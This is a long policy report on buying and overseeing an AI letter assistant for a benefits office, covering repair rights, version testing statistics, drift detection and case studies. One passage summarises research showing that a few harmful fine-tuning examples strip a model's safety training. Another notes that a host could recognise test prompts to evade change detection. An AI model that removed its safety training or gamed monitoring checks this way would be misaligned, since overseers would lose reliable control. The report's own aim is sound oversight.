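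The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate's bill did not reach the floor, so negotiators could work from the committee's text instead, as POGO (2026) explained in September. They had not published an agreed text by 5 December. Robertson (2026) wrote in July, in *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights*, that a repair provision would probably survive. That may be right, but both chambers had also backed one the year before, and it did not survive.

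Companies are still trying to get the default removed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) that the Department can already negotiate for extra data whenever it finds it needs them. The Chamber prefers a House proposal for a mediation body and an intellectual property ombudsman. But if the Department waits to buy the data, only one company can sell them by then, and that company knows the Department has no alternative. Mediation might settle a single dispute faster, but the Department would still have only one seller.

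The other objections are about what happens to the data afterwards. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, warned that an earlier proposal would have let the Department pass a company's repair information to its direct competitors and permitted reverse engineering. Rowe and Kearby, in *Trade Secrecy and the Government's Right To Repair*, answer that trade secret law already has mechanisms for controlled disclosure, which the Department and its contractors have failed to use.

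The Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon’s “Right to Repair” Crusade* questions whether data are the main problem. It cites a federal audit of Army ground vehicles in which a lack of parts accounted for 70% of the readiness shortfalls of the Bradley Fighting Vehicle. This is a good reason to doubt that repair rights would fix most broken vehicles, but a weaker reason to refuse those rights, since a second factory could make a scarce part if it had the drawings.

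Even if the 2027 proposals become law, they would do little for AI repair. The Senate default applies to "noncommercial products", as Defense Daily noted, so it would probably miss a model that anyone can buy. Both versions cover what a contractor delivers, which excludes a hosted model. The House wording might cover weights on the Department's isolated network, but courts might not accept that weights are software or technical data. The act would not apply to the benefits office, which is a state agency.

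The office can borrow the idea of a default, though. Its contract could entitle it to everything the integrator produces for the assistant, including the system prompt, the code and the test results, unless the integrator lists an item as an exception and gives its reasons before signing.

### The case for a repair right in AI

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who co-founded the AI-testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, argued in a 2024 TED talk that people should have a right to repair AI systems, comparing them to farmers who wanted to fix their own tractors. The main argument for this right is that the people who live with a fault have more reason to fix it than the company that made the system, and often know more about the fault. At the benefits office, a caseworker who has handled housing appeals for ten years can spot a missing deadline that a developer's benchmark would miss.

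The argument is stronger for a public agency than for someone with a broken phone. The phone's owner can put up with the fault or buy another phone, but the benefits office has to defend each wrong refusal at a hearing, and its claimants cannot go to another office. The office also spends public money, so it faces the risk from low bids that POGO describes in defence. An integrator could quote a low price for the assistant and then charge heavily for each change to a prompt that only the integrator can see.

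Advocates also say that repair fits with intellectual property law. The law professor Aaron Perzanowski told the House Judiciary Committee that a right to repair is broadly consistent with nearly two centuries of that law. But he was talking about devices that people own, and an agency that uses a hosted model does not own anything it could open.

It helps to take the items in a repair law one at a time and ask what each would mean for the letter assistant.

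| Item in a repair law | Nearest equivalent for the assistant | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement part | The weights, or continued access to an old snapshot | Developer, or a host with its permission |
| Diagnostic tool | A way to run test letters through the live system, plus the logs | Integrator for most of it; host and developer for their own logs |
| Repair manual | Model documentation, system prompt, filter settings, record of changes | Developer and integrator |
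| Key to a software lock | Permission, under the terms of use, to test the system and adapt it | Developer, host and integrator |
| Ban on parts pairing | Code that can call another company's model | Integrator |

The integrator controls most of the items in the table. The office could get a good diagnostic tool and most of a manual without asking the developer for anything secret.

A manufacturer can lock a machine's software and then rely on section 1201 of US copyright law, which forbids people to break a technical lock on a copyrighted work. The Copyright Office reviews exemptions every three years. Whiting and Gee (2024), in a paper for the Texas Public Policy Foundation, call these exemptions a "safety valve". One that took effect in 2024 allows people to break such locks to repair commercial food equipment, including McDonald's ice cream machines.

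An exemption would not help the office much. In the same 2024 review, researchers asked for permission to get around locks when testing generative AI for bias and other harms. The Copyright Office recommended against it because the main obstacle was companies' control over their own platforms, not section 1201. A company can suspend an account for breaking its terms, and no copyright exemption requires it to restore the account. If the developer's terms ban systematic testing, the office needs the developer to waive the ban in writing.

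### Where the comparison with machines fails

A repair usually restores a machine to its original condition, as when a technician replaces a tractor's worn pump. A model's weights don't wear out, and when the laid-off car workers' letters caused drift, a spare copy of the model would have made the same mistakes. The office needed to change the assistant, and most repair laws barely address improving a product.

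The comparison with spare parts works best for a regression, where there was a good earlier version to restore. Even then, the developer can keep a snapshot's file indefinitely at almost no cost, so it could hardly say that the snapshot was no longer available. It withdraws a snapshot because serving it ties up expensive chips. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a planned service life of 14 months, while California expects the maker of a $150 toaster oven to supply parts for seven years after it stops making the oven.

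The states that let manufacturers replace a product instead of supporting its repair come closest to what AI developers already do. When a developer retires a snapshot, it offers customers a newer one, which might count as good service by Texas's standard. But the replacement may be what caused the benefits office's problem. The Repair Association's 2027 template allows a replacement only with the owner's written consent, and an office could ask for the same condition.

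The other large difference between AI systems and tractors is that model weights can be copied. A spare pump lets a farmer fix one tractor, while the weights let an agency, or anyone who steals them, run the whole product. A developer's reluctance to hand over weights is therefore much easier to defend than a manufacturer's reluctance to sell a pump.

### What suppliers have to lose

The weights may be worth more than everything else a developer owns, and a leak would be permanent. Trade secrecy is therefore a strong reason not to give them to every customer that asks, but it hardly justifies withholding the logs of an office's own letters or the integrator's prompt for a letter assistant, which is mostly the office's own rules in plain English. If a secret bears on a fault, the integrator could let a few named people read it under a confidentiality agreement. A clause like the one in Texas,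 which gives up secrecy wherever the repair requires it, would be too broad for an AI contract unless it excluded the weights, because an office could argue that repairing almost any fault in a model requires them.

Suppliers can also argue that disclosure helps attackers, since someone who knows exactly how a filter works can write a letter that gets past it. Carmakers raised a security objection against the Massachusetts repair law. A brief in that case, published by the digital-rights group EFF (2021), replied that keeping vehicle data secret runs against well-known cybersecurity practice. Outsiders who can examine a system find flaws that its maker missed. This argument is only partly convincing for AI. A carmaker that learns of a software flaw can usually fix it completely, while an AI developer may only be able to make a trick against its model less reliable. An office should be able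 to see and test its filter settings, but there is no need to publish them.

Some repairs could undo safety work. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that further training on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened it, though by less. An office that retrained a model on its own letters could therefore weaken the model's safety training without thinking to test for it. Returning to an old snapshot carries a milder risk, because it may bring back a weakness that the developer has since reduced.

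The developer can manage much of this risk if the retraining happens on its own computers, where it can screen the examples and test the result. The office could also accept a security exception to its right to the old snapshot, as long as the developer has to say what the danger is. Otherwise, a developer could call any retirement a security matter.

A developer with thousands of customers can fairly refuse to change shared weights to suit one of them, because retraining has side effects. But the office can often get what it wants from a small additional set of weights, which the host loads on top of the shared model only for the office's requests. Cloud companies have sold this kind of customisation for years. The complaint about cost remains, since every old snapshot or custom version a developer keeps running uses chips that could be serving other customers. That is a reason for the office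 to pay, and perhaps to share the bill with other agencies that want the same snapshot.

The last objection is that the integrator will not want to take the blame if the office edits the prompt and the letters go wrong. The Consumer Reports template frees manufacturers from liability for damage that an owner or independent repairer causes, unless the fault lies in the original design or manufacture. The same rule would work for the assistant if everyone could tell who had changed what. The integrator could record each edit with a name and date, and run an agreed set of test letters before and after it. The parties would still argue over cases where two changes interact, such as a new prompt and a new filter in the same week.

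### A ladder of rights

An agency can ask for several rights that fall between accepting whatever the supplier does and demanding the weights. Costs to both sides rise as the rights get stronger. The table lists the rights for the benefits office, from weakest to strongest.

| Right | What it lets the office do | Cost to the office | Cost to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes and retirement | Prepare, and connect a new fault with a recent change | One named person who reads the notices | Very little |
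| Documents, including the prompt and settings | See what the assistant was told to do | Time to read them and keep them current | Some writing; loss of secrecy over the prompt |
| Logs and test access | Find which layer caused a bad letter | A tester; secure storage for private letters | An interface, staff time and a little computing |
| Consent to new versions, with a period to go back | Refuse a bad version or undo a switch | Probably a fee; slower improvements | Chips for the old snapshot |
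| Freedom to change the prompt, documents and code, or hire someone to do it | Fix most faults outside the model without waiting | A competent contractor; responsibility for its own edits | Loss of paid support work |
| Retraining a custom version on the host's computers | Correct habits that instructions can't | Hundreds or thousands of corrected letters; full retesting, repeated for each new model | Storage, screening and chips for one customer |
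| Holding the weights | Keep the model for good and change anything in it | Servers and at least two engineers | For a closed model, the risk of losing its main asset |

The office should insist on notice, documents, logs and test access, because all four cost little to provide. If each letter leaves a record of 50 kilobytes, a month's logs come to about two gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Running 500 test letters adds just over 1% to the month's traffic. The main expense is staff to read the results, and the rights are of little use without them.

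The price of the right to go back to an earlier version can depend on the model's developer, who is outside the contract. At two cents a gigabyte, the file for an open-weight model with 70 billion weights costs about $3 a month to store. Keeping that model ready to answer on two suitable chips at, say, $3 an hour each would cost about $4,400 a month, or 11 cents for every letter the office receives. A closed model from a leading developer may need far more chips, though the developer could spread the cost over every customer that still wanted the old version. The office would need the old version for only about ninety days after each switch, which would have been long enough to go back when the missing appeal rights showed up in complaints after six weeks.

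For most offices, the right to change the prompt, documents and code is probably worth more than any right over the model. Many faults start in those parts, and an ordinary software contractor can work on them. The office needs the passwords, instructions and old tests as well, because a new contractor can do little with the code without them. The right should also let the office connect the system to a different model, so that the integrator cannot tie the office to a developer the office has fallen out with.

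Retraining a custom version makes sense when a fault keeps coming back whatever the prompt says and the office has enough corrected letters to train on. An office that wants the weights should start with an open-weight model instead of trying to obtain a closed model's weights. As a possible compromise, the developer could deposit the weights with a third party, which would release them if the developer fails. A later section discusses this option.

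The office has the most bargaining power before it signs, when several integrators still want the work. It could ask each bidder to quote separate prices for three options: 90 days of access to the old snapshot, a full handover of the prompt and code, and a custom version. A very high quote for handing over the prompt is a useful sign of what support will cost later.

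## Testing new versions and noticing unannounced changes

The benefits office has to test the assistant whenever the integrator proposes a new version, perhaps within the GSA clause's target of 30 or 15 days. Between upgrades, the office has to keep checking for unannounced changes.

### Choosing the letters and the scoring rules

A good test set consists mostly of real letters from residents. The office could draw 1,000 at random from the past year, so the mix of questions matches its normal post. An experienced caseworker would then write what a correct reply to each letter must contain, such as the rule, the amount and the appeal deadline. The office also has to store each letter with the case notes and regulations as they stood when it arrived. Otherwise the assistant would answer a March letter using November's notes, and a scorer might mark a good draft as wrong.

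The test set should also include letters that caused trouble in the past. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of cases that covers an organisation's main tasks and its earlier failures. The organisation reruns the set whenever the model version, the prompt templates, the search method or a large part of the document collection changes. The tester checks the new answers for new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of private data, but doesn't require them to match the old answers word for word.

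Testing with the same letters every year makes the results comparable, but the correct answers can change. If the legislature raises an income limit, the office has to update the expected replies, or a correct draft will fail the test. The office should also add recent letters every few months and report the results for those letters separately.

The office needs to decide what counts as an error before anyone reads a draft. A wrong amount, a wrong date or a missing appeal notice would count, but a clumsy sentence probably would not. The scorers should not know which version wrote which draft. Two caseworkers should also score the same 100 drafts early on, because disagreement about ten of them would be much larger than most differences between versions.

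Ordinary software can check dates, amounts and cited rules. A language model could check the rest, but changing that model can change the scores. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured this effect in models that judge whether search results are relevant. With one prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash got wrong 2.3% of the judgements that Gemini 3.7 Flash had got right. With the same prompt, GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28.0% of those that GPT-4o Mini had got right, and with another prompt the figure was 11.5%. An office that uses a model as a scorer should therefore pin it to one snapshot and regularly compare its scores with a caseworker's.

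### What 1,000 letters can show

The old and new versions should answer the same letters. Suppose the old version makes errors on 60 of the 1,000 letters and the new one on 75. The letters then fall into four groups, depending on which versions made errors on them.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 895 | 45 | 940 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 30 | 60 |
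| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The 895 letters that both versions got right, and the 30 that both got wrong, give no information about which version is better. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the other 75. If the versions were equally good, those letters would split about evenly between newly wrong and newly right, like 75 tosses of a coin. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

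(45 − 30)² ÷ (45 + 30) = 225 ÷ 75 = 3.0

Two equally good versions would produce a value this large about 8% of the time. By the usual 5% convention, the office has not shown that the new version is worse. If it tested 2,000 letters and found the same rates, 90 would be newly wrong and 60 newly right. The value would be 900 ÷ 150 = 6.0, which chance alone would produce about 1.4% of the time.

The 1,000-letter result does not show that the new version is safe. The best estimate is still a 1.5-percentage-point drop in accuracy, or 600 more wrong replies a month at 40,000 letters a month. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 80 fewer wrong replies a month to about 1,280 more.

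The office can work out beforehand how small a loss its test could find. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired test will detect four times in five:

2.8 × √(share of cases that changed ÷ number of cases)

With 7.5% of letters changing, the smallest loss the office could detect four times in five is 2.4 points for 1,000 letters and 1.7 points for 2,000. Detecting a loss of 1.5 points that reliably would take about 2,600 letters. A test of 1,000 would detect it only about 40% of the time. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a similar limit for comparisons of prompts that sort documents. About 1,000 documents were enough to detect differences of 1.2 to 2.4 points, while 38,377 were enough to detect differences of about 0.35.

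An office that tested the old version on one batch of letters and the new version on another would need an even larger sample, because one batch might be harder. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gave formulas for planning such comparisons that treat test questions as a sample from a larger population. That approach suits the office, which cares mainly about how the system will handle next month's letters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared Miller's formula for separate batches with McNemar's test, which uses the same cases for both versions. Across 40 pairs of models, the paired test typically needed less than half as many cases. For the benefits office, separate batches would have to be about 1.7 times as large as a shared batch.

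The office can't count on saving work by testing only the letters most likely to go wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that no single measurement taken while a model runs could predict in every case which correct answers a new version would lose. The paper expresses the loss as a share of the answers the old version got right, which for the office is 45 out of 940, or 4.8%. This is the figure to give the integrator, because the assistant used to handle all 45 of those letters correctly.

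Returning to an old version can also lose correct answers. In the study of relevance judgements, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, but returning to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's. If the office has used a version for several months, it should test a return to the previous one as carefully as an upgrade.

### Setting the pass mark

The office should write down its pass mark before it sees any results. Afterwards, the integrator will want to finish the migration and caseworkers may have come to like the better-written drafts, so both can find reasons to excuse a disappointing result.

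It is better to choose the largest loss the office would tolerate and approve the new version only if the results rule out a larger one. Approving it unless McNemar's test shows a loss would reward careless testing, because with only 100 letters the test could detect so little that almost any version would pass.

Statisticians call the two-sided form of this approach equivalence testing. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used it to show that eight high-scoring models performed alike, within a margin of five points fixed in advance. This is a stronger result than failing to find a difference. At the benefits office, five points would be 2,000 letters a month, so the office should choose its own margin. The office also needs to test in only one direction, since it is not a problem if the new version is better.

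A stricter margin requires a larger test. Suppose the office will accept a loss of at most one point, or 400 more wrong letters a month. In a test of 1,000 letters, even a new version that made exactly as many errors as the old one would fail, because the results could not rule out a loss of up to 1.4 points. The office would need to test about 4,600 letters to give an equally good version a four-in-five chance of passing. If scoring a draft takes three minutes, scoring both versions' drafts would take 460 hours, or about three months of one person's time. A two-point margin would need only about 1,200 letters, but the office might then approve a version that got up to 800 more letters wrong each month.

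A program could reduce the reading by comparing the two drafts of each letter for the rule cited, the amount, the deadline and the appeal notice, and sending a person only the pairs that differ. Letters that both versions get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison. If a fifth of pairs differed, scoring would take about 92 hours. The program would miss faults outside those four items, such as a draft that answers the wrong question, so caseworkers should also read a few hundred of the remaining pairs.

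An average also treats all errors as equal. Someone given a wrong form number may only have to make another phone call, while someone who isn't told an appeal deadline can lose the right to a hearing. The office could use the margin for ordinary mistakes but stop the switch if even one appeal notice is missing, until someone has explained and corrected the error.

The developer may retire the old snapshot regardless of the test results, but if the new version fails in the first week of testing, the agency may still have time to try another model or arrange for caseworkers to draft the riskiest letters themselves.

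No settled standard exists for much of this. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". It invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to testing language models with automated benchmarks. In a separate report on statistics, NIST analysed 22 models on three popular benchmarks and showed how to estimate uncertainty more efficiently. Both documents will help an office design its tests, but neither can determine how many wrong benefit letters are acceptable.

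### Looking at small groups of letters

A new version can pass overall while handling one kind of letter badly. Suppose that one letter in 50 leads to a refusal of an emergency payment, and the new version leaves the appeal notice out of a tenth of those refusals. A random sample of 1,000 letters would contain about 20 such refusals. On average, two would lack the notice, but there is a 12% chance that none would. If the office added 100 emergency refusals to the test, it would expect ten failures and would almost certainly see several. It should report these added cases separately so that they don't distort the overall error rate.

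The office should choose its groups in advance. For the letter assistant, sensible choices would include refusals, letters in Spanish, scanned handwriting, and letters that mention violence or suicide, which a filter might block. Each added group makes a false alarm more likely. If an office checked 20 groups at the 5% level and the new version was no worse for any of them, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* warns that results for subsets can be unstable even when they are statistically significant. An alarm in one group is therefore a good reason to draw another 100 letters of that kind and test again.

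### Testing the assistant as it runs

Test letters should take the same path through the live assistant as real letters, with the same account type, documents and settings, but stop just before the caseworkers' queue. This tests the search, prompt and filters as well as the model.

Changing only the search step can cause regressions. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced BM25, an old keyword search, with newer search models and kept the same language model. The test questions required facts from several documents. For 143 of them, one new search model lost useful passages that BM25 had found. The language model's answer went from right to wrong on 24 of these 143 questions (16.8%), compared with 6.3% in a control group of the same size. The rates for two other search models were 21.2% and 15.2%. Most of the lost passages did no further damage because the language model was already getting those questions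 wrong. An office would have had to test the search and the language model together to measure the harm, because testing only the search would have overestimated it and testing only the language model would have missed it.

The office can also run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks. Both versions draft a reply to each incoming letter, but caseworkers see only the old version's drafts. This shows how well the new version handles current letters and how often the filters prevent it from producing a draft. The trial roughly doubles the cost of running the model, and somebody still has to score a sample of the hidden drafts. The integrator must also make sure the hidden version can't send anything or change a case record.

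### Detecting a model that changed without notice

Acceptance tests are useful only if the model doesn't change after the office tests it. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected the bugs. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites this as a reason for customers to run their own checks.

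The simplest check is to send the same prompts every day and compare the answers with a statistical test. The test is needed to tell a real change from ordinary variation, because a model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently even when nothing has changed.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced an early test for unannounced changes. They collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a trusted copy of a model and from the service under test, then measured whether answers differed more between the two sources than within each one. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test typically had a 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressing the weights to save money. In summer 2024 they checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of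 Meta's published weights. False alarms would account for only one or two of these. Each check cost less than a dollar.

*You've Changed* (2025) proposed collecting larger samples of text from fixed prompts at different dates and comparing them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two samples come from the same source. It also suggested that developers share the collected text to spread the cost. Agencies that use the same snapshot could also share their text, provided the prompts contain no residents' data.

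An agency that pays a host to run an open-weight model can get a better reference by obtaining the weights itself. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that compares the host's single answer to each prompt with about 100 answers from the tester's own copy, checking whether the host's answer ranks where it should among them. The tester needs a machine that can run the model, but only for the test.

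Newer methods are much cheaper because they look at a single fragment of output. Before a model picks a fragment, it calculates a probability for every candidate, and some services will report the logarithms of the highest ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a service the letter "x", asked for one fragment of reply, and recorded these numbers. The numbers vary slightly between requests, so the method compares the average of several old readings with the average of several new ones. It then shuffles the old and new readings together many times to estimate how often chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed.

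The researchers tried this on 290 deliberately altered copies of five small models. They scored each method on a scale from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (always rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one).

| Method | What the tester needs from the service | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking 100 algebra questions | Answers | 0.88 | $332 |
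| Comparing samples of whole answers, as in 2024 | Answers | 0.67 | $146 |
| Tracking log probabilities | Probabilities for one fragment | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | The first fragment, with randomness at its minimum | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row is only roughly comparable because border inputs come from the 2026 paper, which tested nine models instead of five. A border input is a prompt for which two fragments are almost equally likely to begin the model's reply. At the lowest randomness setting, an unchanged model still alternates between the two, but even a tiny change to its weights usually makes it produce only one. The tester finds such prompts by sending thousands of short inputs three times each and keeping those that get different replies.

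Three repeats of a single border input would not be enough for monitoring. If an unchanged model is equally likely to output either of two fragments, three repeats will all give the same fragment a quarter of the time, while ten repeats will do so only 1 time in 512. Chauvin and colleagues used three repeats of each of five prompts, averaged the results, and counted a change on a live service only if it lasted at least four days.

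Log-probability tracking of 189 commercial services over more than four months flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in 19 OpenAI services. Testing with border inputs flagged eight changes among 53 services in 23 days. One of the eight matched a notice from the host, Together AI, that it had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model.

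Most of the other suspected changes have no such confirmation. Two of the hosts the researchers contacted would not share details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly. Two more did not reply. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach reported log probabilities, and about 78% of those checked in 2026 had a usable border input. A host could also recognise the test prompts and keep giving the old answers to them.

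These methods can't show whether a change made the letters worse, so the office should rerun its test letters after an alarm. It should also set the alarm threshold high, because people would soon ignore frequent false alarms. An hourly check with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year, while a daily check at the same rate would raise about four.

The integrator is better placed to run the one-fragment checks because these checks need direct access to the model. The office can run the same 50 letters through the whole assistant every night and have a program check the rule, amount, deadline and appeal notice in each draft. This test would also catch a changed prompt, a missing regulation or a broken template, which a test of the model alone would miss.

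To detect drift, the office also has to score new letters, because the fixed ones stay the same while the real post changes. If a caseworker scored 100 a week, a month's 400 would be enough to notice a rise in errors from 6% to 10%. The office can also count how often caseworkers rewrite a draft, which takes almost no extra work.

### Sepsis alerts in the pandemic

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital faced what looked like drift in a model from Epic Systems, a health-records company. The hospital used the model to warn staff about patients who might develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It switched the alerts off between three and four weeks after admitting its first Covid patient.

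The hospital's AI committee blamed the pandemic for the model's spurious alerts. The model was raising them because the patients had changed and fever was no longer the same sign of bacterial sepsis, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). The committee's chair co-wrote the letter.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that an average of 9% of patients set off an alert each day in the week that began three weeks before a hospital's first Covid case, and 21% did three weeks after that case. The number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The researchers did not check whether the alerts were accurate. Some of the extra ones may have been, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients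 were sicker. The figures show that the burden on nurses grew, and they are consistent with the committee's explanation but do not prove it.

Michigan acted because nurses complained. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts had already reached 15% in the second week after the first Covid case, so a daily count might have given warning a little earlier. The benefits office could similarly count letters by type. If questions about severance pay jumped after the car plant closed, the office would know to score more of those drafts before complaints arrived. The office also needs someone with the authority to stop the assistant, as the hospital's committee had.

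Epic released a new version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on about 227,000 patient visits at four health systems, including Michigan. The new version produced the alerts while the old one silently scored the same patients, which allowed a direct comparison. The new version did better at every site, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

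The new version scored lowest at Michigan, where only 13% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, at a setting that caught 60% of cases. The alert threshold that caught 60% was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. All four hospital systems had tuned the model on their own past patients before using it. A hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed many cases or overwhelmed its nurses with alerts. Similarly, a benefits office can't rely on tests that its integrator ran for another state. Doctors in the study saw the new version's alerts and may have ordered more tests because of them, which could have made the model look more accurate than it was. The office's silent trial would avoid this problem.

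### Police cameras with the wrong settings

Several California police departments found that settings they had not approved were letting other agencies search their licence plate data. The data comes from cameras that photograph passing cars, and the supplier, Flock Safety, runs the database. State law forbids California police to share this data with out-of-state agencies or the federal government. Testing the AI's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the cameras were reading plates as usual.

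The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) says that Flock turned on a nationwide search setting for the city's first camera from August to November 2024, without the police department's permission or knowledge. Federal agencies that gained access included offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. Agencies that the police had not approved could also search data from 29 of the city's 30 cameras through a statewide search function. The department disabled that function on 5 January 2026, more than 16 months after the first camera went live.

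According to the Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police turn off license plate cameras after data sharing breach* (2026), the breach was discovered after the newspaper requested public records. The City of Mountain View credits the discovery to an audit that its police department started, and says the request arrived while the audit was under way. The police chief turned the cameras off on 2 February, and the city later decided to remove them.

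The Ventura County Sheriff's Office switched off the national search for its license plate readers in June 2023. It checked its records on 11 February 2026, after hearing about other departments. According to its *Flock Safety Automated License Plate Readers and Data Security* (2026), the search had been on again from 19 February to 19 March 2025, and agencies outside California had queried the data just over 364,000 times. In 299 of those searches, the stated reason referred to immigration enforcement. Nobody knows whether any search returned a Ventura record.

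The sheriff's office could not establish why the setting changed. Flock offered three possibilities: a county administrator, a Flock employee or a software bug. It said its logs were too limited to tell them apart. The county investigated its own staff and ruled them out. In an email to California police on 3 February, Flock Safety (2026) placed more responsibility on customers, writing that they choose whom to share with and can see their sharing settings at all times. A month later, in *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California* (2026), the company took "full accountability" for the inadvertent sharing and said it now permanently logs every change to these settings.

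Even if the settings were visible all along, someone had to check them to notice the change. A quarterly check in Ventura could have missed the whole month. A daily check would have found the change after about 13,000 searches at the average rate. The sheriff's office now audits its settings and access logs every day.

The benefits office can use a short program to compare the assistant's live settings every night with a list the office has approved. The list should include the model's name, the upgrade setting, the filters, the system prompt, the documents the assistant searches and the people who have access. The office should keep a copy of each night's settings, because Mountain View and Ventura both found that the supplier had not kept the records they needed. The copies would at least show which night a setting changed, which would help the office find the cause.

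## Finding the cause of a failure

On Monday 9 November, a caseworker at the benefits office opens a draft decision refusing a woman an emergency payment because she applied more than 14 days after losing her job. That is the general limit, but since 1 October people who lost their jobs in a mass layoff have had 30 days, including those at the car plant, where she worked. The office's nightly check shows no change to the settings. The integrator suspects the model, because the assistant moved to a new snapshot of it a week earlier.

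That guess may be right, but the office shouldn't let anyone act on it yet. It should first save the evidence, then reproduce the fault on a test copy and change one layer of the assistant at a time until the fault disappears. Meanwhile, caseworkers can write refusals of emergency payments by hand.

### Saving the evidence

A quick repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. If the integrator immediately adds "layoff claimants have 30 days" to the system prompt, the drafts may improve, but the office won't know what other errors the same fault has caused.

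The office has the woman's letter, her case notes and the draft. The integrator has the full request its code sent to the model, including the system prompt and the retrieved passages, and the model ID returned with the answer. The host has its own record of the request, but it can usually find that record only from a reference number in the integrator's log. The contract should therefore require the integrator to keep the whole request, the answer and the reference number. If the host deletes its records after 30 days and a fault does not show up in appeals for six weeks, the host's record of the first bad letters will be gone.

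*GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (Subject to Inquiry, 2026) describes a rule in GSA's March draft that would have made contractors report incidents within 72 hours and keep the related material for 90 days. The office could adopt a similar rule but should ask the integrator to keep the material until the last affected appeal closes, which may take longer than 90 days.

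Federal agencies may also have a weaker claim to logs than under GSA's March draft, which counted logs and metadata as government data. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final definition of the government's "Data Outputs" leaves out "technical system-level generated information", which could describe much of a log. The final clause also requires contractors to permanently delete government data, including indexes, caches and backups, when the contract closes. This protects residents' privacy but could erase evidence during an appeal. Zava notes that the agency can direct otherwise in writing, but staff have to remember to do so.

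### Making the fault happen again

The integrator sets up a test copy with the settings, documents and case notes as they stood when the assistant wrote the draft. A model picks its words partly at random, so one attempt is weak evidence. For example, the office might run the woman's letter through the copy 30 times and find that 24 drafts apply the 14-day limit.

A fault that appears only some of the time is harder to trace. If it appears in one draft in ten, ten attempts in a row will come out clean 35% of the time even if nobody has fixed anything. The chance of a clean run is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of attempts, so it takes 29 attempts to bring it below 5%.

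Some faults won't reappear in testing. The 2025 bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure affected only some requests, so a customer's test could have missed them. For such faults, the office needs the host's record of the original request, because a repeated request may be routed differently.

Paragraph (j) of the GSA clause, or a clause copied from it, would let the office test the assistant as its caseworkers use it. To diagnose a failure, the office also needs the integrator to be obliged to change one part of a test copy on request.

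### Changing one layer at a time

The order below starts with what the office controls and ends with companies it has no contract with. If all drafts stop at once, the office should look at retirement notices first.

| Layer | Test | Who holds the evidence | Term that obtains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency rule | Check the expected answer against the law on the date of the letter | Office | None needed |
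| Settings | Restore the settings from before the fault | Office, if it keeps nightly copies; otherwise integrator | Right to read and export the settings |
| Retrieved documents | Paste in the correct passage by hand | Integrator, in its search logs | Right to logs; for agents, paragraph (f) of the GSA clause |
| System prompt | Restore the previous prompt | Integrator | Right to the prompt and its edit history |
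| Integrator's code | Read the full request, then run the previous release | Integrator | Right to logs, and a root-cause report like Australia's cure plan |
| Filter | Restore the previous filter settings, if the host allows it | Host, sometimes developer | Flowdown of duties on logs and notice |
| Snapshot | Send the same request to the old and new versions | Host for its records; developer for what it changed | Overlap period, as in paragraph (i) of the GSA clause |

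At the benefits office, the caseworker remembered the rule correctly, and restoring the old settings and prompt makes no difference. The search log shows that the assistant retrieved the right regulation. But when a tester pastes the passage on mass layoffs into the request, all 30 drafts are correct, so the passage is being lost somewhere between the search and the model.

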